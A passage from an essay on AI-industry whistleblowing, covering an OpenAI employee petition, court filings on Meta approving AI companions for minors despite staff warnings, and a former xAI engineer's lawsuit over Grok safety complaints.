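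Formal access for approved evaluators doesn't replace informal contact, though. A safety researcher who used to send rough ideas to a friend at another organisation may now decide it isn't worth the risk, and nobody outside would notice. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". If far fewer sign the next one, that would be some evidence that employees have become more wary of speaking out, but they could have other reasons for not signing.

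### When insiders say nothing to reporters

Secrecy also does harm, especially when employees raise a problem internally and managers overrule them. *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*, a Reuters story carried by Aaj News, reports that documents filed in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general indicate that Mark Zuckerberg approved letting minors use AI companions even though safety staff had warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions. Meta's staff had raised their concerns through internal channels, as companies want them to. The public learned of the warnings because the state obtained the company's messages through the lawsuit.

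Siddiqui and colleagues reported that some safety staff at X had trouble finding out which team at xAI to warn. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about Grok's safety and that the company fired him in September 2025, before he could give a planned presentation on it to company leaders. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported his lawsuit the following June. His claims are untested, but if they are true, xAI missed a chance to deal with the problem privately.

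Telling a reporter might not have helped either. Business Insider published the xAI workers' accounts the same month that Kim says he was fired, and in December xAI still made its image-editing tools available to all X users.
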